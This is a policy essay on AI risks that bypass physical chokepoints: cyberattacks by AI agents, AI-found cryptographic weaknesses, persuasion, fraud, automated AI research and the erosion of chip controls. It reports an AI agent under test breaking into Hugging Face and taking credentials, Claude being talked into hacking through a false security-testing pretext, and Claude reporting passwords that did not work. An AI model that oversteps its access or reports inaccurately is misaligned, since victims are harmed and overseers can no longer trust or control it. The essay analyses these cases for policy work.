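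Companies can also legally stay outside a permit system. In 2025 Tesla launched a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in which an employee sat in the driver's seat and used the car's driver-assistance software. Because of the employee, the service didn't need a driverless permit.

### What delay costs

Permits also do harm when they hold back something useful. Suppose driverless cars had half the death rate of human drivers and did a tenth of America's driving. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so each year of delay would lead to about 2,000 deaths that the cars would have prevented. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the question in more detail and found that allowing the cars once they were slightly safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

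The lawyer Ariel Wolf says in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* that California's rules took between eight and 13 years to write, depending on when the count starts. At least 26 other states welcomed driverless testing with looser rules, so companies could work there in the meantime, and California's delay mattered less to people outside the state. Similarly, a town that refuses a data centre gives up jobs and tax revenue, but people who use AI lose little if the company builds it somewhere else.

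In medicine, the delay is often a wait for an appointment. New patients in large American cities wait about 26 days on average to see a doctor, according to survey data that Medical Economics (2026) quotes from Doctronic, which has a commercial interest in the figure. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may go without them during that time, which does more damage than waiting for acne cream.

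Officials have a reason to be too cautious. If a robotaxi kills someone, the victim's name is in the news, but nobody can name the people an earlier approval would have saved. Companies have the opposite bias, since they earn little until they get permission. Approval in stages eases this conflict because some people benefit while the evidence comes in. For example, Nolla's first 100 patients can get their treatment before the pilot ends, and two doctors check each prescription.

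## Which risks need no new physical input?

Many harmful projects never pass through a place where someone could enforce a permit, such as a pharmacy counter or a public road. One way to find them is to list the new physical items an offender would have to obtain. A laptop and an internet connection don't count, because billions of people already have them. The list for a biological attack includes DNA, living cells and laboratory equipment, while the list for stealing a password may be empty.

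If the list is empty, no supplier can refuse the order, and an overseer has only time to work with. The second half of the test therefore compares the response window, W, with the time an authority needs, T:

T = time to notice + time to understand + time to get permission + time to act

The authority can prevent the harm only if T is shorter than W. A bank that automatically blocks suspicious payments has a T of seconds, while a police force that needs a court order may have a T of weeks. AI shortens W whenever it speeds up the offender's work. It can also shorten T, but mostly by helping the authority notice and understand the threat faster, because people usually still give the permission.

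### Break-ins that take hours

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used the company's Claude models for spying in September 2025. Anthropic believes they worked for the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the hackers targeted about 30 companies and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. They got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences.

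The hackers needed no new physical inputs, only Claude accounts and some hacking tools, most of them free to download. They got into only a few of their targets. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, so people still had to check its results. Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims as it went. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail to verify the story, but events in 2026 make it easy to believe.

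The most serious documented case since then is probably a series of break-ins at American government agencies in autumn 2026. The hackers used Artex, a program that directs a team of AI agents (models that operate other software and carry out many steps by themselves). A Chinese engineer released it in July to help organisations test their security, and hackers adapted it, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). In November the CIA and at least two other spy agencies found that intruders had entered a system the agencies use to analyse public information.

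By December, officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible. Some suspected the same hackers of breaking into the FBI's national crime database and the Agriculture Department, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). China routinely denies such accusations. The known damage is less serious than the victims' names suggest. The spy agencies lost only unclassified information, and nobody outside the government knows how much the other breaches matter.

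The speed of AI-driven intrusions is better documented. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes intrusions that went from choosing a target to high-level access in under three hours. Italy's cybersecurity team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, and Switzerland confirmed five attacks by AI agents in late November, four of them successful, as The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports. Two of the Swiss victims run critical infrastructure, but neither suffered a major disruption.

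For an outside authority, T is far longer than that. The FBI published its alert on 13 November, about three months after the first Artex attacks it knew of. The developer had withdrawn the code on 8 October, but by then others had copied and modified it. In early November, researchers could still find more than 1,600 Artex control panels on the open internet. Only the victim's own security staff, or software acting for them, could have responded within three hours.

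Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds hacking tools for the government, told Nextgov/FCW that attackers who move fast give up stealth and depth. Artex typically tries one known flaw after another, which produces a burst of unusual traffic that a well-run network can detect. An intruder also needs time to find and copy anything valuable, so a defender who misses the break-in may still limit the loss.

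It is hard to say how common such attacks are. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 published cases since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did, 177 of them in the first ten and a half months of 2026. AI carried out a substantial part of the attack in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. The list includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, and journalists now look harder for AI than they did two years ago. Still, a rise from none to nearly half is too steep for extra attention to explain all of it.

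*AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agent's security skills. The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Checks on customers or materials could not have prevented this, because nobody had bought anything or meant any harm.

### Flaws in the mathematics of encryption

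Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly enough to break it. Finding a shortcut requires no laboratory or material, and the discovery gives off no sign that an inspector could detect.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and have restricted access to the findings. They see no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

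The companies have not named the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that the most common elliptic-curve systems are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA may be safe for now. He based this on the wording of the government's advice, not on the findings themselves.

The week's announcements also caused some confusion by covering a separate discovery, Anthropic's theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards themselves. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company sees no practical break but is "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. So AI has already begun to probe the replacements that the world is hurrying to adopt, though they still look much safer than the encryption they replace.

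Some of this research is quick. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model needed about 60 hours. Two companies also found the December weaknesses independently, within months, which suggests that a third could. Keeping the findings secret gains time but can't stop others from doing the same mathematics.

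The response window here can be less than zero. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, warns that adversaries already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If messages must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break it in z years, then some secrets will leak whenever

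x + y > z

Suppose a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for 20 years and the ministry needs four years to switch encryption systems. The last message it sends under the old system is safe only if nobody can break that system for the next 24 years. Switching faster protects future messages but not those an adversary has already recorded. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a file, are easier to protect because a forger has to break them while people still rely on them.

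Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. American federal agencies have until 2030, a deadline that an executive order moved up from 2035 earlier in 2026. Part of the delay comes from replacing hardware. The NSA tells organisations to identify equipment that they can't update, and *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Owners will have to replace such devices one by one, so defenders must wait for deliveries while an attacker can work entirely on computers.

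### Persuasion and fraud

The largest study of AI persuasion so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular view. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that the models had not tried to persuade. The study covered 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted about nine minutes.

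Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a single message written by the same model. When the researchers combined everything that made a model persuasive, it shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. In the conversations they followed up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. That is a large effect for one short chat, but the participants were in a paid survey, and most people would not otherwise spend nine minutes arguing with a political chatbot.

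Further training aimed at persuasion raised models' persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructing a model to pack its replies with facts and evidence raised it by 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A small open-weight model tuned for persuasion did about as well as GPT-4o, so limits on chips would do little to prevent this use. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and in the most persuasive set-up about 30% of factual claims were wrong.

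A campaign to influence an election through many separate conversations needs no new physical input, and it is hard to define how long authorities have to respond. No single conversation does much damage. An electoral authority might notice the pattern only after the vote, when it has the least power to correct the harm.

Fraud leaves clearer records because victims report it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. That was around 4% of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. The real figure for AI could be much higher, since victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them. The reported figure could also overstate the effect of AI, because many of these frauds would have worked without it.

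In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. The criminals needed recordings of the real people, which were already online, and bank accounts to receive the money.

### AI research on chips already installed

AI could also improve AI without new chips. Algorithmic progress lets the same chips train a better model or run more copies of an existing one. If the model can do research, the copies can search for further improvements that make the chips more productive again. Researchers call a very fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

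Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends first on how hard new ideas are to find. Economists measure this with r, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. At r = 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2.8 times as much research and the next doubling comes sooner. At r = 0.8, the software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, and each round takes longer than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review, cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on limited data.

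That calculation leaves out the chips that researchers need to test ideas. If a company had a million AI researchers but a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

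Their method relies on the fact that companies buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. If K is the computing power a company uses for research, L the number of researchers, r the price of computing power (a different r from the one above) and w the researchers' wage, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

The slope, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. The baseline estimate was about 2.6, which means labour and computing power can replace each other quite easily. In that case, adding more AI researchers could speed up progress without limit, even with a fixed stock of chips.

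In their "frontier experiments" version, Whitfill and Wu instead define K as the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of the leading models. The elasticity then falls to about zero. At that value, labour and computing power work only in combination, so extra AI researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

The same history can suggest that computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, or that they can't. Suppose a company has 100 times as much computing power per researcher as it had ten years ago, and leading models take 100 times as much to train. The increase in raw computing power looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But each researcher still runs the same number of full-sized experiments. The company kept paying for them even though each one now costs far more, so it probably can't do without them.

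The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough. Researchers often test a method on small models and extrapolate, which supports the baseline version. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and a company finds this out only by paying for the large run. The review calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow as the leading models do.

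Newer models haven't settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a company could also run short of the chips it needs to run its AI researchers and to train its next model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let the same chips do more research from improvements that let AI take over tasks only people could do, but leaves the experiment bottleneck to later work.

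Whitfill and Wu's data also end before AI did much research. An AI that picks experiments better than people needs fewer of them, and in Jaffe and Sherburn's test the best model already got 2.3 times as much from its chip time as human experts did. This makes the bottleneck looser than the zero estimate suggests, but probably doesn't remove it, because even a perfectly chosen experiment needs chip time.

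An outside authority could easily miss the start of such a loop. A government that relied on chip sales as a warning sign would see nothing unusual, because the company running the loop would already own the chips. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, and the public learned of it nine months later, when the company chose to publish its figures. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan warned in December against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

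### How much hardware each risk needs

All four risks still depend on chips, so the chip supply limits how much of each can occur at once. The number of chips a single project needs varies enormously.

| | Response window | Time a response has taken or will take | Computing power for one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Hours | Ten days to map one campaign; three months to a public alert | A few rented chips |
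| Broken encryption | None for messages already recorded | Until 2027 for two AI companies; until 2030 for federal agencies | Undisclosed |
| Persuasion | Unclear; the harm builds up gradually | Possibly until after the vote | One chip or less |
| Fraud | Until the money moves on | Hours to days, if the victim reports it | One chip or less |
| Automated AI research | Probably months | Nine months before outsiders saw OpenAI's figures | Tens of thousands of chips |

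The estimate for break-ins comes from an attack that began on 25 September 2026. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes how a hacker set AI agents on more than 1,200 websites, and they got into about 100 companies over the next few weeks. The hacker spent about $5,000 on access to models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or about $50 per break-in. At $2.50 an hour, $5,000 would rent one H100 chip for about 12 weeks. A project of this size is far below the limit in the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

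Chip supply matters more to an attacker who wants to run many campaigns at once. At the same rate, a thousand campaigns would cost $5 million and need 3,000 to 4,000 chips for three or four weeks, still far fewer than developers typically use to train a leading model. Automated AI research is the only risk on the list that a chip shortage would clearly hold back, and it would mainly hold back newcomers, because the leading companies already have chips.

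Some of these harms also end with a slower step. A fraudster needs the victim's bank to send the money, and then has to move it out of reach. In 2024 the FBI's complaint centre froze about two thirds of the money in the cases where it asked banks to step in. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from India's cybersecurity agency that attackers now abuse companies' trusted internal processes to trigger payments. Constantin (2026) notes in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that having a person approve payments, as the FBI advises, could still block the last step.

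An attack on a power grid has to affect physical equipment, which people can inspect and repair. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The hackers had spent months inside the power companies' networks, learning how each one worked. AI could greatly shorten that preparation, but it would not have helped the crews reach the substations faster.

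Workers can restore power by driving to a substation and closing a breaker by hand, but no similar physical step can undo the theft of a secret or a change in people's opinions.

### Could a cyberattack alone cause a catastrophe?

Some people who worry about AI-assisted biological weapons doubt that hacking by itself could do comparable harm. They expect attacks to prompt defenders to invest, so each successful method soon stops working. The evidence so far mostly supports them. Britain's cybersecurity agency finds that AI agents exploit old weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured systems, which organisations already know how to fix. Hugging Face detected and contained its rogue intruder largely with AI of its own.

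Past events also support their view. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment. The shipping company Maersk lost almost all its computers, then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Trade continued, and the attack is not known to have killed anyone directly.

But Maersk was also lucky. The journalist Andy Greenberg found that the company had lost all but one copy of the database that controlled access to its network. The surviving copy, in Ghana, was spared because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Defenders' ability to adapt after an attack helps only if the first attack leaves them able to do so.

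The main reply to the sceptics is that many organisations now depend on the same few systems. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a 1% chance of a crippling attack in a given year. If the risks are independent, about ten hospitals fail each year and the rest can take their patients. If all 1,000 rely on one supplier with a 1% chance of failing, the average is still ten a year, but all the hospitals fail together in about one year in a hundred and none fail in the other years.

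Attackers already target shared systems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a flaw in one website tool let hackers put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and Equifax. Officials had not linked that attack to AI. In an Artex attack on customers of one backup service, the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts, according to the FBI alert reproduced in *FBI warning* (JC Post, 2026). Governments worry more about a flaw in the mathematics of encryption than about a flaw in any one program, because encryption is the most widely shared system of all.

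Defenders also adapt at different speeds. A large cloud company can fix its software overnight, while a small water company may have nobody to install the fix and no budget for new equipment. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among those at risk. Many of the signatories sell security products or the AI that creates the need for them, but the autumn's wave of attacks has since supported their warning.

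The sceptics are probably right about a typical attack, even a very expensive one. Their case is weaker for an attack that hits many essential services at once and damages equipment that takes years to replace. Nobody has seen such an attack, so estimates of its probability rely on judgement.

A break-in could also do its worst damage by enabling another kind of harm. A thief who copied a leading model's weights would not need the scarce chips used to train it. The *Financial Times* reported in December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. The newspaper relied on security reviews that Anthropic says the RAND Corporation conducted without access to Anthropic's systems.

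## How long does a physical chokepoint last?

A chokepoint can fail overnight if someone steals the finished product, but most weaken gradually as buyers find other suppliers or learn to need less of the controlled item. Economists have tracked this decline in the American methamphetamine market.

### A shortage that lasted 18 months

Illegal laboratories make methamphetamine from ingredients such as ephedrine, which is also used in cold medicines. In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of these ingredients nationwide. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that after the shutdowns, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%.

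The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests took longer, but came close to their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no sign of a substantial drop in property or violent crime at any point.

They think the action worked as well as it did because so few companies sold the ingredients, and they doubt a similar one would work for cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg later estimated that state rules on cold medicines cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36% (*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, 2013). But the supply of the drug may not have fallen, because Mexican producers could make up the difference.

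Controls on AI chips should last longer than that. A new ephedrine supplier needs a chemical plant and a willing buyer, while a new supplier of leading AI chips needs years of work and machines that only ASML makes. Smugglers and Chinese chipmakers are weakening the controls anyway. The controls also weaken because the number of chips needed to train a given AI model keeps falling, whereas chemistry sets a minimum amount of ephedrine for each gram of the drug.

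### How many chips the same model needs

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. The largest training runs have probably passed that figure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To perform 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a developer needs about 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 a second, so the developer needs about 29,000 of them.

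Algorithmic progress then reduces the number. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The last column of the table uses 760 H100s because November's American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies begins to apply at roughly that number.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | H100s needed after three years | Time until 760 H100s are enough |
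|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1,100 | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold | 29 | 1.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | One, for about two weeks | 11 months |

At the slowest rate, a government could still hope to find the chips after three years, since the 1,100 needed would fill a small data centre. At the tenfold rate, the chips needed by then would fit in four ordinary servers.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the study found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The study counted only pretraining, not the later stages of training that produced most of the gains in 2024 and 2025.

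The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages. For each of a dozen levels of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computing power than any before them. The median line fell sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most fell about sixtyfold.

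The individual lines ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, partly because some joined only two models released weeks apart. A reader objected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Scher removed both and got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection. He forecast about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.

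Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast followers can reach a level that someone has already reached. Catch-up matters most for a chokepoint, and it can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leaders. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) gives an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the larger one's ability with 3% of the computing power. Distillation still requires someone to train the larger model first.

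Ho's personal best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, and that some improvements help mainly at large scale. When researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations would make the transformer more than 20,000 times as efficient, but nobody ran the older design anywhere near that scale.

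If large developers get most of the benefit, a small developer can't count on the headline rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. For models trained with 10^19 operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

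Other evidence points to much faster gains for small developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computing power needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. In September 2026 Magic, a small company, trained a base model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model at predicting unseen code (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). The training used about a fiftieth of the operations and cost roughly $500,000. About 45 H100s could do this training in 100 days. However, Magic matched only the base model, and part of what makes DeepSeek's finished model useful comes from later stages of training.

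Tenfold a year seems a reasonable working figure, though threefold and thirtyfold are both easy to believe.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation covers one successful training run. A real developer also pays for staff, data, experiments and failed runs, so a group with exactly 29 chips would probably not succeed.

The frontier advances too. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. After three more years at that rate, the leaders would be using 125 times as much, while the follower with a few dozen chips would have the equivalent of a three-year-old model. How much protection this lag gives depends on the harm. An old model may be of little use for attacking software that defenders have checked with a new one. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better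 models appear.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' extra chips will eventually make little difference. They start from a standard formula for pretraining loss, L, after C operations:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of computing power can bring the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase removes only about 30% of what remains above that. Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000 on a model. One keeps its spending constant, and the other multiplies it by 3.57 each year. For both, cheaper chips raise effective computing power per dollar 1.4-fold a year, and better methods raise it another 2.8-fold. The gap between their losses grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks. After ten years the gap is about 0.09, even though the second developer is spending more than $300 million on a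 model.

When the gap peaks depends on the formula for how loss falls with computing power, and an earlier estimate puts the peak only after about ten years. Low-budget models have quickly approached the best ones on a benchmark, but Gundlach and colleagues call the evidence on small training budgets inconclusive, and some of it suggests that the gap is steady or growing. They are also unsure that the argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on their own output. This is now a serious limitation, since OpenAI's o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o at roughly the same loss.

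### Can chip controls slow the search for better methods?

If researchers need many chips to find better methods, chip controls might slow the progress that weakens them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much computing power the original research on each improvement had used.

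About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total operations set at the number used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Nine needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could do in a little over a day.

The study counts only published successes, so it tends to understate the compute needed by omitting failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps at full size. However, researchers under a cap would also find ways to use less compute. The number of operations used per improvement has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical improvement will involve around 1,000 H100s. A cap might therefore slow progress more in future than it would have in the past, but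 today's controls on China are far too loose to have that effect.

A worldwide limit on computing power could do more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that capabilities would eventually stagnate if computing power stopped growing, because past improvements mostly helped large training runs. It adds that researchers might then turn to methods that make better use of small runs, which chip inspectors are least likely to find.

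### Training in pieces and thinking for longer

Inspectors can easily find 29,000 chips in one building, but they would have more trouble finding 38 buildings that each held 760. Developers normally keep chips together because they exchange results after every training step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes over the internet. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that this can reduce traffic between sites several hundredfold. In 2026, another group used volunteers' chips in different places to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights).

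Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic between sites, though a careful developer might disguise it. Each option means monitoring more people who have done nothing wrong. November's American rule already counts linked data centres as one, but officials still have to find out that they are linked.

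A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work on each problem for longer. One rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to run a model can replace a tenfold to hundredfold increase in the computing power used to train it. Running every request ten times as long would be ruinously expensive for a company with a hundred million users, but it might cost a few dollars for somebody who wants the answer to one dangerous question. A threshold based on training would not count this extra work. Very long runs do need large clusters, though, which overseers may already be watching.

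### Weights that nobody can take back

Both methods still require work that a person can skip by downloading or stealing the weights. Barnett notes that the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte. A file that size fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary gigabit connection could copy it in a little over two hours.

If a company has shared a model's weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but nobody could be sure that no other copy existed. Even a company that wants to delete its own model can't prove the deletion to a rival government, because training leaves many copies and saved versions on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, which is why he thinks governments should prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model instead of trying to contain it afterwards. He includes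 in that category models that could help build a dangerous successor.

### Keeping the option to stop

Barnett wants governments to be able to halt AI development if they later decide that the risks are too high, but he does not ask them to halt it today. The halt he describes would ban training above a set amount of computing power. Large clusters would move to monitored data centres, new chips could go only to those data centres, and governments would limit research that made the threshold easier to evade. Rival countries would inspect one another. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

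He lists 15 developments that could make such a halt harder and rates how reversible each one is.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods and longer inference; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can sustain and copy itself |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
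| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; countries refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

The first row consists of knowledge and software. A government with enough money and political support could recover untracked chips, but it can't make researchers forget a method. The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he gives no probabilities.

He recommends starting with inexpensive measures. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking equipment in only a few countries, and fund tools that can distinguish training from inference. They would also exchange information with China and require developers to report what their models can do. Small buyers would face limits on buying chips directly but could rent computing power instead.

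The argument is convincing for inexpensive measures that take years to set up, such as a register of chips, but weaker for expensive ones. Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance when a development has gone too far, but the same reasoning could support almost any restriction at almost any time. Limiting direct sales would also give a few cloud companies more power over everyone else's research. A government that doubts it would ever want a halt also has less reason to adopt measures that keep that option open.

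In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object to judging danger by computing power at all. They argue that American officials chose this measure because chips, unlike intentions and effects, are easy to count, inspect and license. The 2023 order, for instance, cited biological weapons and hacking as its reasons but used a computing-power threshold to decide which models it covered. They say later officials could easily trade the limits away for commercial advantage because officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent.

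In Gupta and Reddie's best example, Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on devices roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200. No plausible limit on training would cover these models. Gupta and Reddie would instead test what systems can do and define a weapon by its capability or intended use.

A count of chips can't detect a small model built for one purpose, but it may still work for general models that can do research or plan an attack. Testing has to wait until a model exists, and by then somebody may already have copied the weights. Officials can check computing power before a model is trained, provided they keep lowering the threshold as training methods improve.

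### Using the time

A control that will stop working in three years can still be worth having if people use those years to prepare. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an adaptation buffer, which starts when a leading developer first builds a model with a dangerous ability and ends when almost anyone can get such a model.

The chip example gives a rough estimate of how long the buffer lasts. If the first such model takes 29,000 H100s to train and a small group can obtain 29, the buffer lasts 6.3 years if progress is threefold a year, three years if it is tenfold and about 20 months if it is sixtyfold. It ends much sooner if a company releases a similar model's weights or someone steals them. Security at the leading companies therefore affects the buffer's length as much as chip controls do.

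Someone outside the company also has to know that the buffer has started. A nine-month delay, like the one before OpenAI published its pretraining losses, would use up almost half of a 20-month buffer, so developers would have to test for dangerous abilities during training and report them promptly. Defenders then need to use the new model, for example to find and fix flaws in widely used software, before attackers can use it.

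Slow physical jobs have to start first. American companies that supply synthetic DNA to federally funded researchers have until October 2027 to meet the new screening rules. That deadline would fit within a three-year buffer, but the 2030 deadline for federal agencies to replace their encryption might not. A water company that waits for a proven attack before ordering new equipment could still be waiting for delivery when the buffer ends.

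AI companies could gain more time by slowing down at the frontier. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki for companies to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Such a pause would delay the next dangerous ability, but it would not extend the buffer for abilities that leading models already have, because followers could keep catching up.

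The buffer also helps only if people can use it to prepare. A hospital can install better software and a government can stockpile vaccines, but nobody can protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. When a harm has no good defence, the buffer only postpones it, and Barnett's case for never training the model is strongest.

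## How can risks without a physical gate be overseen?

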